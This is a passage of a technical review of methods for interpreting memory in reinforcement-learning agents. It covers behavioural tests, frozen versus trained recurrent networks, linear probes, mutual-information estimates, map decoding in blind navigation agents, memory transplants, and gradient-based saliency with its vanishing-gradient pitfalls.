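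Together, these studies show that "memoryless" describes only the rule a policy uses to turn an observation into an action. The agent's behaviour over an episode can still depend on events long past, because those events have changed what it now observes. This kind of memory is comparatively easy to interpret. When the agent without memory reaches the junction, its observation includes the wall beside it, so a map of the influential tiles could explain the turn, but explaining how the agent came to be beside that wall still means going back to the cue.

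Recurrent agents can use the world in the same way. If a researcher can't find the cue in the memory vector of an agent that solves its task, the agent may be storing the cue in its position.

### Trained and untrained memories

A behavioural test can show that the memory is inside the agent, but not that training taught the recurrent network to store anything. Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights, and this agent learned the timing task as well as the one with a trained LSTM.

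Wang and colleagues repeated this comparison across many tasks with GRUs and with linear recurrent units (LRUs), whose memory vector decays and rotates at rates that don't depend on the input. In one task, the agent sees a single bit and has to report it after a delay. The trained LRU answered perfectly after delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU up to 256, and both the trained and frozen GRUs up to 128.

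They also measured average returns on three groups of tasks, including four screen games from a collection that has a fully observed version of each game.

| Tasks | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 short memory and control tasks | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| 7 simulated robot settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| 4 screen games | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

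Some tasks show larger gaps between agents than the averages do. On the hardest version of one pole-balancing task, the frozen GRU scored 0.70 and the trained one 1.00. The averages also include tasks that can't distinguish between the agents. In all three versions of a guessing game called HigherLower, every agent scored about 0.5, including one with no memory.

Training could still influence what entered the frozen agents' memories, because Wang and colleagues trained the layer that feeds observations into the recurrent network. They also trained a mixing layer after each recurrent unit. When they froze the mixing layers too, the average on the 18 tasks fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU. Much of what these agents learned was how to use traces that a random network happened to keep.

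Even perfect recall of a cue does not prove that the recurrent network learned to store it. To attribute the contents of a memory vector to training, a researcher needs to compare the network with an untrained one of the same design.

Trained and frozen networks may store information differently even when their scores are similar. Training could have completely reorganized the trained GRU's memory without this being visible in the average return.

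### Keeping a cue and replacing it

The T-maze tests whether an agent can remember a cue, but many tasks also require an agent to stop using an old cue. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this second ability with the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors that each begin with a new sign. Only the latest sign matters at the next junction. The agent sees each sign for one step and then sees only its position in the corridor, so it can't use which side it walks on to record the sign.

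They compared an LSTM agent with three newer designs and a memoryless network. GTrXL is a Transformer that keeps a cache of past activations. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that decay exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix and learns which parts of it to strengthen or weaken. All corridors had the same length in one condition, while in the other the environment drew each length at random, from one step up to a maximum. The table gives the share of episodes each agent completed.

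| Corridors | Length in steps | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

An agent that guesses at every junction completes three corridors one time in eight and ten corridors about one time in a thousand. FFM is the clearest case of an agent that can keep a cue but can't reliably replace it. It was perfect with a single corridor of random length and failed completely with three. When the lengths were fixed, it handled even ten corridors, perhaps because each sign then appears at a predictable step. GTrXL's failures are weaker evidence of trouble replacing cues, because it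 did no better than chance with one corridor of ten steps.

Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does well because of its forget gate, which can clear a memory cell when a new sign arrives. They also tested a GRU and a simple recurrent network without gates. The simple network worked in only a few of the settings that differed from its training, and the GRU worked in more. The LSTM did best when corridor lengths changed.

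This supports the view that gates matter among recurrent networks, but the comparison with FFM and SHM is less reliable. All agents trained for 2 million steps, but with very different settings. The listed batch sizes imply about 39,000 weight updates for the LSTM agent and about 1,500 for FFM and SHM, so the newer designs may have learned less. The paper reports ten runs per setting, but some of its standard errors, such as 0.31, are too large for ten scores between 0 and 1. Either those scores come from fewer runs or the figures are not standard errors.

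Part of the ranking was reversed in a second task, Color-Cubes, where the agent has to fetch coloured cubes on a grid after the colours have disappeared from view. With one cube, the LSTM agent succeeded 52 percent of the time, while FFM, SHM and GTrXL always succeeded. With three cubes, some of which jumped to new places, every agent scored zero, so it's unclear whether the agents failed to remember or never learned the task.

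Old memories can also harm an agent that tries the same task repeatedly. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) tests for this by comparing agents that keep their memory between attempts with agents whose whole memory is wiped. On one maze map, an agent with a recurrent summary memory reached more goals when it kept its memory. Two versions of another design, Memo, declined to a few goals per measurement window when they kept theirs, but stayed near their early level when it was wiped. A Transformer with access to its full history declined even with wiping, so stale memory can't be the only cause of its decline. The comparison covers only that map and gives only point estimates, and the paper presents it as descriptive.

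### What behaviour leaves open

Behavioural tests establish the minimum that an agent's memory must distinguish. If an agent receives the same observations after two different histories but acts differently in the two cases, its memory vector must have differed when the observations became the same.

If the agent acts the same way after both histories, its memory may still differ between them in a way that affects its actions only in situations the experimenter hasn't tried. In the T-maze with unreliable signs, for example, the size of the lead may affect the agent's turn only if further signs appear.

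In the Endless T-Maze, an agent that always follows the latest sign may have erased the earlier ones, or it may have kept them all and learned to use only the last. Nothing later in the maze depends on an old sign, so no test within the maze can distinguish these two cases. "Rewriting" therefore describes the agent's behaviour, and its memory vector may still contain the earlier signs.

No behavioural test can show whether a cue is stored in one number of an agent's internal state or spread over all of them, because agents with re-encoded memories behave identically. Déletang and colleagues note that an experimenter can also change the internal state directly, but choosing a meaningful change requires some idea of what the numbers represent.

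## Decoding what the memory contains

The usual way to find out what a memory vector represents is to train a probe. The experimenter runs the agent for many episodes and, at every step, records the memory vector and a quantity from the simulator, such as which arm of the T-maze holds the treasure. The probe learns to predict this quantity from the vector. The agent's weights stay fixed, so training the probe doesn't change what the memory contains.

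Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

For a quantity with two values, such as Up and Down, the probe predicts one value if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Because the probe weighs all the numbers together, it can find information spread across the whole vector.

Whether a linear probe succeeds depends on how the agent encodes the quantity. In the T-maze with unreliable signs, a linear probe could recover the log-odds exactly from the memory of an agent that stores the log-odds, but only approximately from the memory of an agent that stores the probability, although both memories hold the same information. A small neural network could recover the log-odds from either memory, but a probe that flexible may also do computation that the agent never does. Even a linear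 probe could do this if a memory held ten signs separately, because it could add them up to predict the running sum whether or not the agent ever did.

### Controls for a probe

Probes can fit coincidences in their training data, so researchers test them on whole episodes held out from training. If individual steps were split at random instead, the test set would contain near-copies of the training data, because neighbouring steps in an episode have almost the same memory vector. If the environment has many maps, the test episodes should also take place on maps that don't appear in the training episodes.

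A probe trained on the memory vector can also succeed by using information about the current observation. In the wide T-maze of Déletang and colleagues, a probe for the cue could score about 98 percent just by using information about the nearest wall in the memory vector. To check for this, researchers can train another probe on the current observation alone. Only the memory probe's improvement over this second probe is evidence of memory.

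As a further comparison, the experimenter feeds the same observations and actions to an untrained network of the same design and probes its memory vector to check how much of the score is due to training.

### Mutual information

A probe's score depends on the kind of probe. Mutual information measures how much the memory vector reveals about a quantity without reference to any probe. For two quantities X and Y with separate values, it is

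I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) p(y) is how often they would occur together if X and Y were unrelated. In that case, every logarithm is zero and so is the total. In the original T-maze, a memory that always records the layout correctly shares 1 bit of information with it. If the memory is wrong in one run out of ten, it shares only 0.53 bits, even though a probe could still decode the layout correctly 90 percent of the time.

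Re-encoding a memory with an invertible function doesn't change its mutual information, so an agent that stores log-odds and one that stores a probability get the same value. However, mutual information includes everything that could in principle be extracted from the vector, even in a form that the agent's own layers can't use.

With dozens of numbers in the vector, nobody can tabulate how often each combination occurs. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore estimated the mutual information between memory vectors and beliefs with a neural network. The network, T, gives a score to any pair of a memory vector and a belief. Some pairs are real, meaning that both come from the same step, and others are random combinations. Training adjusts T to maximize

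(average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of eᵀ over random pairs)

Once the units are converted, this difference can't exceed the true mutual information except through sampling error. A better scoring network brings it closer to the true value.

### Information about the belief

Lambrechts and colleagues applied the estimator to five recurrent designs: the LSTM, the GRU, the simpler minimal gated unit, and two "bistable" cells called BRC and nBRC. They trained each design four times per environment. The networks learned to predict each action's Q-value, the discounted total reward that would follow it, and the agents chose the action with the highest predicted value.

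Three of the environments were T-mazes. Two had corridors of 50 and 100 steps. The third also had a 50-step corridor, but the agent moved in a random direction 30 percent of the time, so it could not be sure of its position. The other two were versions of Mountain Hike, in which an agent crosses a mountain landscape and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. It has to reach the top quickly while staying on high ground. In the varying version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. Exact beliefs are impractical to compute for continuous positions, so the researchers represented each belief by a set of sampled states.

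Returns and mutual information both rose during training, and networks with more information about the belief tended to earn more:

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The relation also held between designs. On both measures, BRC was among the best in the 50-step T-maze and among the worst in Varying Mountain Hike.

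In the 50-step T-maze, the agent can be in 51 positions in each of two layouts, which makes 102 world states. An optimal agent visits them equally often, so a complete record of the state contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, the highest possible value. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits in this maze and about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits in the 100-step maze.

These memories held far more than the one bit the task requires, because position accounts for log₂ 51 = 5.67 of the 6.67 bits. The training method explains why an agent would track its position. Rewards lose 2 percent of their value per step of delay, so the correct Q-value of walking towards the treasure grows from about 1.5 at the start of the corridor to nearly 4 at the end. The agent sees the same picture throughout the corridor, so a network can predict this value only if it counts steps. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, estimating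 Q-values generally takes a richer summary of the history than acting optimally does.

The total is also hard to interpret because position makes up so much of it. Every network that reached the maximum return in the 50-step maze had at least 5 bits. But a memory that recorded position perfectly and lost the information from the sign would have 5.67 bits, and its agent would still have to guess which way to turn at the junction. A separate probe for the layout would show whether the memory held the one bit needed to choose correctly.

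Another, simpler weakness of the correlations is that they combine networks from different stages of training, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. An agent's policy also affects how much there is to remember, since an agent that rarely gets far along the corridor visits fewer states. To address this second problem, Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on histories from other policies, including a completely random one. Random histories don't change as the agent learns, yet the memory's information about the belief still rose during training. It was lower when the histories were more random.

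Another experiment included variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received a noisy observation of each. As a GRU agent trained, the information in its memory about the relevant variables rose and the information about the irrelevant ones fell, and both trends continued long after the agent had learned the optimal policy. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the memory still contained more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. The number of bits a memory holds about something is therefore a poor guide to how much that thing matters to the agent.

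### Recovering the belief itself

In a T-maze without random moves, the agent can always work out the world state, so its belief gives that state a probability of 1. A memory that represents uncertainty then looks the same as one that records only the state. The two can differ when the agent faces real uncertainty, as in the T-maze with unreliable signs. There, the upper arm is more likely after either one "up" sign or two, but the agent's belief in it is 0.80 after one and 0.94 after two. If a probe recovers both probabilities from the memory, the memory must contain more than which arm is likelier.

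*Echo of Bayes* (2025) reports that, in two environments, probes on the memory vectors of trained recurrent networks reconstructed whole belief distributions that closely matched the true ones. This is stronger evidence than recovering only the most likely state. However, the memory could still be a record of past observations from which the probe computes the belief.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier compared the memories of trained agents with those of ideal agents, in both directions. The trained agents faced a new task in every episode and had to learn about it as they went. In one task, the agent chose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. An optimal agent needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine.

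The researchers trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine-style tasks. They then fitted one network to translate the LSTM's memory vector into the ideal statistics, such as the counts, and another to translate the statistics back into a memory vector. They checked how close each translation came to its target vector, and whether the receiving agent's own output rule produced the right predictions or actions from it.

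The trained agents behaved almost exactly like optimal ones, and the translations were usually close. However, the translations for untrained networks were often about as close. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an untrained LSTM retains enough of its input for a flexible translator to recover the counts.

In the check on outputs, translating the LSTM's memory into the ideal statistics preserved the agent's outputs well, but translating in the other direction did not. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, suggest that the LSTM probably gives different vectors to histories that an optimal agent treats alike. For example, a win followed by a loss on one machine leaves the same counts as a loss followed by a win. If the LSTM stores a different vector for each order, the counts can be computed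 from either vector, but they don't determine which one the LSTM stored.

Kuo and colleagues use the two-way comparison because ordinary decoding measures only correlation. Across a range of tasks, they found that agents trained on reward alone could act nearly optimally without storing a compact version of the belief in memory. When they instead trained the memory to predict upcoming observations and rewards, it matched the ideal statistics more closely in both directions. A one-way probe would miss the extra information in the reward-trained memories because it tests only whether the belief can be recovered from them.

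### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The memory of a blind agent is a good subject for probes, because the agent can't observe the layout of a room when it needs it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. Each agent received the location of its goal, and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It had no camera or sense of touch, so it could detect a wall only when it tried to move forward and its position changed less than usual. Its LSTM had a memory vector of 3,072 numbers.

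In houses it had not seen in training, the agent reached the goal 95 percent of the time, usually by following walls. To find out how much of the past it relied on, Wijmans and colleagues recomputed its memory at every step from only the last few observations. With just the current observation, it almost always failed. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The exact figure is uncertain because the agent had not trained with a shortened memory, but the experiment shows that the agent's success depended on old information.

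A linear probe predicted from the memory vector whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98 percent accuracy on held-out data. A probe using only ten of the vector's 3,072 numbers reached 96 percent. Wijmans and colleagues compared these scores with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A better comparison would be a probe on the agent's last action and last two positions, which nearly determine the answer. A probe might also score well on the memory of an agent that stored only its most recent inputs.

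Drawing a map requires longer memory. The researchers trained a decoder network to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using only the agent's final memory vector, and tested it in new houses. The overlap between predicted and true maps averaged 32.5 percent for trained agents and 12.5 percent for an untrained network that received the same inputs along the same path, so training accounts for much of what the decoder could recover.

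Some of the map came from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, as in a corridor. The decoder had learned what houses usually look like and filled in the map accordingly.

The result also did not clearly extend to agents with a depth camera. By the same measure of overlap, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one, 42.9 to 40.1 percent. When the researchers averaged the accuracy for open and blocked areas, the trained network scored higher, 61.8 to 53.1 percent. An agent that can see the room has less need to remember its floor plan, though it might remember something less detailed, such as which rooms connect.

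The blind agents remembered some parts of their paths better than others. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict where the agent had been at earlier steps. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory vector from a different run. The errors were larger for detours in which the agent went out and came back in a loop. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets detours because they don't help it reach the goal. But a decoder's failure is weaker evidence than its success, since the memory might hold the detour in a form that the decoder did not learn to read.

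### One agent's memory in another

Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether another agent could use what the memory held. They let one blind agent, the donor, walk from a start point to a goal. They placed its final memory vector in another blind agent of the same design, the recipient, and sent the recipient from the same start to the same goal. The recipient had learned during its own training to navigate with donated memories, but neither agent had trained in the test houses.

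The researchers measured path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failures scored as zero. Donors averaged 62.9 percent and recipients 85.0 percent. Recipients skipped the donors' detours and sometimes cut across floor the donors had never walked on. They did equally well going from the goal back to the start, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

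The donated memory accounted for about 13 points of the 22-point improvement. Recipients that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 72 percent, which is about 13 points lower than those with a trained donor's memory but still well above the donors. Part of their lead over the donors arises because the researchers left out the 5 percent of episodes in which the donor failed and scored zero. Without those episodes, the donors' own average would be about 66 percent.

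The transplant resembles a probe, but its output is a walk instead of a number. It shows that the donor's memory contains information about the house that another agent can learn to use. It doesn't show that the donor used this information in the same way, because the recipient's weights had adapted to donated memories. The donor got worse when the researchers shortened its memory, which is better evidence about the donor itself but doesn't identify which part of the memory it needed.

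### Past and future positions

Researchers also use probes to estimate how far back an agent's memory reaches and whether it contains plans. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid where an agent must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it, and its memory is a GRU state of 512 numbers. It first explores in widening loops and later returns to places where it found food.

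Linear probes on the GRU's memory vector predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of long memory and planning in an agent built without an explicit model of the world.

Besides the reward, however, the agent's training included an objective to predict its own position relative to the start. Without this objective, the probes did no better than chance, so training on foraging alone did not make position decodable. The objective also improved the agent's performance in large arenas, but removing it had little effect on how the agents moved. Either the usual movement patterns don't depend on position information, or the agents trained without the objective stored it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

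Each episode also supplied both training and test data. The probes were trained on the first 75 percent and tested on the rest, so the training data included every arena used for testing. One probe did work across many arenas, so it is less likely to have relied on the features of any one arena.

Decoding a future position doesn't show that the agent planned to go there. An agent halfway down a corridor will probably be further along it ten steps later, and its current position and direction are enough to predict this. Wijmans and colleagues could predict their blind agents' positions about ten steps ahead. Over longer periods, the predictions went wrong when an agent had to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that knew it would have to turn back would have taken another route.

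In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) probed an agent that steers a simulated drone past ten moving intruders. The agent had an LSTM because its traffic data arrived late and sometimes not at all. The researchers trained linear probes on 250 simulated flights and tested them on 250 others. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. When predicting the drone's position and its distance from the nearest intruder, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.84 for 10 steps earlier and between 0.55 and 0.64 for 30 steps earlier.

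A probe on the current observation might roughly match these scores for position, so their slow decline may not reflect a fading memory. The observation includes the drone's distances from the edges of its 20-metre square, which are enough to work out its current position. The drone flies 0.15 metres per step, so it can't have been more than 1.5 metres away 10 steps ago, or 4.5 metres away 30 steps ago. If its positions were spread evenly over the square, guessing that it was where it is now would score about 0.97 for 10 steps and at least 0.70 for 30. Real flights are less evenly spread, which would lower both figures. Still, a score of 0.6 for an earlier position is evidence of memory only if the observation alone scores lower.

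Conrad and colleagues focused on what happens when a human pilot or a safety system takes over for a while and then hands back control. After an interruption, task information was harder to decode from the agent's memory. To test whether the information was gone or just encoded differently, the researchers also trained new probes on the interrupted flights. They still caution that lower decodability doesn't prove that information has been lost, since linear probes can't find every encoding.

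Larger drops in decodability were associated with worse later performance. In the quarter of flights with the smallest drop, 39 percent failed with the interruption but succeeded without it, compared with 54 percent in the quarter with the largest drop.

An interruption changes the drone's position as well as its memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers transplanted the memory vector from an interrupted flight into the agent during a matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. Later collisions increased by 4.6 percent. Unlike the blind recipients, this agent had not trained with transplanted memories, so the result is direct evidence that its memory affects its flying. But because the transplant replaced the whole vector at once, it is unclear which of the decodable quantities caused the increase.

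### Decodable information that the agent may not use

A probe detects only what the experimenter chose to test for. A probe for the road sign, for example, will not reveal that the memory also holds a step count. If every probe in a study tests for position, the results cover only position. Probing results are therefore an incomplete list of what the memory contains, and they may omit the most important quantity because nobody thought to test for it.

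The range of recorded histories also limits probes. Most studies record memory vectors while the agent follows its own policy, so some situations never occur and some quantities always occur together. In the wide T-maze, a probe that detected the nearby wall instead of the cue would fail only if the experimenter pushed the agent across the corridor before recording its memory. Without such interventions, a probe that works on ordinary episodes may fail in new situations.

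Even a perfect probe can pick up information that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a T-maze agent records the sign in two numbers of its memory vector, but only one of them affects its turn at the junction. A linear probe could rely on the other number and be right every time, even though erasing that number wouldn't change the agent's turn. So researchers who used probes to find plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban also changed the agents' memory and watched where they moved.

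## Tracing which past observations affect an action

Saliency methods, unlike probes, start from an action and estimate how much each earlier observation contributed to it. They usually measure this with a gradient, the rate at which the action's score would change if one number in an earlier observation changed slightly.

### The gradient through the memory

Let y be the score that the network gives an action at step t, and let oₖ be an earlier observation. A small change in oₖ alters the memory vector at step k, which alters the next memory vector, and so on up to hₜ, which determines the score. The chain rule of calculus turns this sequence into a product:

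∂y/∂oₖ = ∂y/∂hₜ × Jₜ × Jₜ₋₁ × … × Jₖ₊₁ × ∂hₖ/∂oₖ

Each J is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how the memory vector at one step responds to small changes in the vector at the previous step. For a memory of 256 numbers, each Jacobian has 256 rows and 256 columns. If the agent saw the sign 50 steps ago, the product contains 50 Jacobians. The formula holds every later observation and action fixed, so it measures only the influence that travels through the memory vector.

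Training uses the same product to carry errors back through time, so saliency also has the vanishing gradient problem. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) compares the product to one of ordinary numbers, which can shrink to zero or grow without limit as factors are added.

A simple example is a memory that stores one number, keeps 95 percent of it at each step and adds the current cue: hₜ = 0.95hₜ₋₁ + cueₜ. The Jacobian of every step is 0.95, so the gradient of the stored value with respect to a cue 50 steps earlier is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. This gradient is accurate because the memory is linear. Raising the cue by 1 always raises the stored value 50 steps later by about 0.08, and the policy can still act on the cue by giving the stored value a large weight.

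Comparing gradients between steps can still mislead. If the network responds equally strongly to all its inputs, the picture of the junction gets 13 times the weight of the sign, even though the picture is the same in every episode. Multiplying each gradient by the difference between the observations in the two episodes corrects for this. Only the sign then gets any weight, because the difference at the junction is zero.

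### A decisive cue with no gradient

A different one-number memory works like a latch:

hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁ + cueₜ)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The memory starts at 0. The cue is +3 if the sign reads Up and −3 if it reads Down, and it is 0 at every later step. The first step therefore sets the memory to about 0.995 or −0.995. The memory stays near that value because tanh(3 × 0.995) is also about 0.995. At the junction, the agent turns up if the memory is positive.

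The Jacobian of this memory is 3(1 − hₜ²), which is about 0.03 when h is 0.995. Over 50 steps, the product is around 10⁻⁷⁶, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. A saliency map would therefore show no influence from the sign, even though replacing +3 with −3 reverses the turn. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change, since lowering the cue from 3 to 2.9 would make no difference to the agent.

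Pascanu and colleagues explain that when the product of Jacobians approaches zero, the memory is close to settling at a value that it would also reach from anywhere nearby. This helps a latch keep its stored bit, because small disturbances die out. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi proved in 1994 that gradients vanish especially severely when a network has to store an early event robustly. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, attributes the difficulty to the same product.

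Over a long enough delay, the leaky memory's gradient also approaches zero, because every cue fades towards the memory's single resting value, 0. A gradient near zero can therefore mean either that the memory has lost the cue or that it has stored it securely.

Integrated gradients, the technique from the CoinRun study, should in principle solve the problem. It adds up the gradients along a path from one input to another, and for a path from a cue of −3 to a cue of +3, the exact total is the full change in the memory, about 1.99. In practice, a computer samples the gradient at a limited number of points, and almost all of the latch's change occurs in a tiny interval around a cue of 0, where the memory is balanced between its two resting values. After 50 steps, the gradient is 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, at a cue of exactly 0 and close to zero almost everywhere else. The computed total would therefore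 be far too large if a sample landed at 0 and far too small if none did. It is much simpler to swap the cue's sign and run the agent again.

### Vanishing saliency in an LSTM

An LSTM can store a bit without working like a latch. If the gates don't change, the gradient through an LSTM cell is multiplied only by the forget gate at each step, so a forget gate of 0.99 leaves 61 percent of the gradient after 50 steps.

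*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this is enough for saliency to find early inputs. The researchers trained LSTMs to sort sequences of 100 steps into two classes. Each step had 100 features filled with random noise. In a known block of steps and features, the researchers added 1 to the noise for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They measured the overlap between the saliency map and this block on a scale from 0 to 1.

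| Informative steps | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The middle row matters most because the LSTM classified nearly every sequence correctly, so it must have used the block, but the map assigned the block almost no saliency. The first row is not evidence against saliency, because 53 percent accuracy is close to guessing and an LSTM that ignores the block should have a blank map. The overlap measure is also strict, and even the best network scored only 0.124.

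Ismail and colleagues attribute the fading of saliency to the forget gate. Their formula follows the LSTM's gated output, so it also multiplies by the output gate and a derivative of tanh at every step. Along the direct path through the cell states, those two factors appear only once, at the end. The formula therefore exaggerates how fast saliency must fade, though their experiment doesn't depend on it.

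Their remedy, input-cell attention, gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at every step, which creates a direct route for the gradient. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) changes the training procedure instead and reports that the LSTM's bias towards late steps disappears on similar data. Both remedies produce a new network, so they can help someone who is about to train an agent but don't explain an existing one.

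*Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a separate network to identify which past observations drive an agent's decisions, without changing the agent itself. The method can be applied to recurrent agents. Its explanations depend on how well the separate network has captured the agent's behavior.

### Games with a known answer

Gradients can also highlight observations that shouldn't affect the action. This error is hard to notice because researchers rarely know which observations an agent should use. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built games in which the relevant observations are known.

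POPGym Arcade has ten games, each in a fully observed and a partially observed version. In Battleship, for example, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. The full version shows every earlier hit and miss, while the partial version shows only the result for the square under the cursor. The two versions have the same rules, rewards, actions and image size, so a researcher can run the same network on both.

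Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including GRUs, LRUs and Transformers, and compared returns in two ways. The observability gap is the return that an agent with memory loses when it plays the partial version instead of the full one. The memory bias is the difference that adding memory makes in the full version, where the agent doesn't need it. The two are related by

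return on partial version = memoryless return on full version + memory bias − observability gap

Two agents can therefore earn nearly the same return for different reasons. On the partial versions, agents with a design called Gated Delta Nets averaged 0.469 and agents with minGRU averaged 0.471. The Gated Delta Nets agents handled hidden information better, with a gap 0.090 smaller, but their bias was 0.091 worse.

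Memory bias was negative for every design, which Wang and colleagues interpret to mean that adding memory lowers performance. Fully observed Tetris strongly affects this result. The LRU agent scored about −0.98 on it, and the memoryless agent scored between −0.21 and −0.57. Averaged over the other nine games, the LRU agent's raw returns were slightly higher than the memoryless agent's.

### Recall density

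To find out which observations the agents relied on, the researchers calculated the gradient of the agent's Q-values at the end of a recorded stretch of play with respect to every observation in it. For each observation, they added up the absolute sizes of the gradients over all pixels and all actions. Dividing by the total for the whole stretch gives that observation's share:

share of oₖ = Gₖ ÷ (G₀ + G₁ + … + Gₙ)

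Here Gₖ is the sum for observation oₖ. Episodes differ in length, so the researchers rescale time to run from 0 to 1 and average the shares over many episodes. They call the result recall density. They also define a version that uses action probabilities instead of Q-values.

In a fully observed game, the current observation determines how much reward the agent can expect. An agent that had learned this would have all its recall density at the last step. But in every game and for every kind of memory, a considerable share fell on the first two thirds of the episode, even though the agents had a connection that let the current observation bypass the memory. Wang and colleagues call this pattern value smearing. It also appeared in the pole-balancing game CartPole when they trained an agent to predict only its immediate reward, and with two other training algorithms.

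They suggest that the networks overfit to the episodes their own policies produce. In those episodes, earlier frames help predict the current one, so a network can rely partly on old frames without making worse predictions. Another possible cause is that recurrent networks retain traces of their inputs even with random weights. Comparing trained agents with agents whose recurrent weights stay frozen would help separate the two explanations.

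The shares in recall density always add up to 1, however small the gradients are, so a high share for old frames doesn't establish that they ever change an action. A low share doesn't rule this out either, because a latched cue would have a share near zero.

### Corrupting one observation

A direct test is to change an old observation and check whether the later action changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* used similar counterfactual tests on claims based on three types of saliency map in Atari games. It concludes that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it, and notes that researchers often interpret them in ways that no experiment could refute.

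Wang and colleagues recorded episodes of trained agents, added noise to a single frame, and passed the altered recordings through the networks again. The later observations stayed the same even if the agent would now have acted differently, so any later change in its preferences must have come through its memory.

In CartPole, one noisy frame could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 or even 100 steps later. The researchers call this recurrent state contamination. They found similar effects in agents trained with other algorithms and other kinds of memory.

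Noise might have such a large effect only because the image-processing layers had never seen a frame like it. To rule this out, the researchers instead shuffled the first few observations of an episode, so that each frame was a normal image and only the order was unusual. Shuffling also disturbed the agents' later preferences in Battleship, Minesweeper and CartPole. The CartPole agent in this test used a Transformer, so the problem is not limited to recurrent networks.

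These tests make a finite change to the past, so they avoid the latch problem, and they measure the effect on the action itself. But they are only examples, so they show that a corrupted frame can change a distant action, not how often it does. A change in the preferred action also isn't always harmful. In CartPole, the agent may be able to correct a push in the wrong direction with just one more push.

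Wang and colleagues did not set out to rank the kinds of memory, and they expect that the LRU's lead in overall return would not hold under other settings. They matched the agents by the size of their recurrent state, and matching them by number of weights or training time could have changed the order. They consider value smearing a possible but unproven cause of memory's negative effect on returns. Their results were similar in partially observed games, but they could not measure the error there because it is hard to say how much credit each old observation deserves. All their agents learned from pixels without a model of the environment, and the researchers don't know whether agents with such models, or language models trained with reinforcement learning, behave the same way.

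### Watching the memory over an episode

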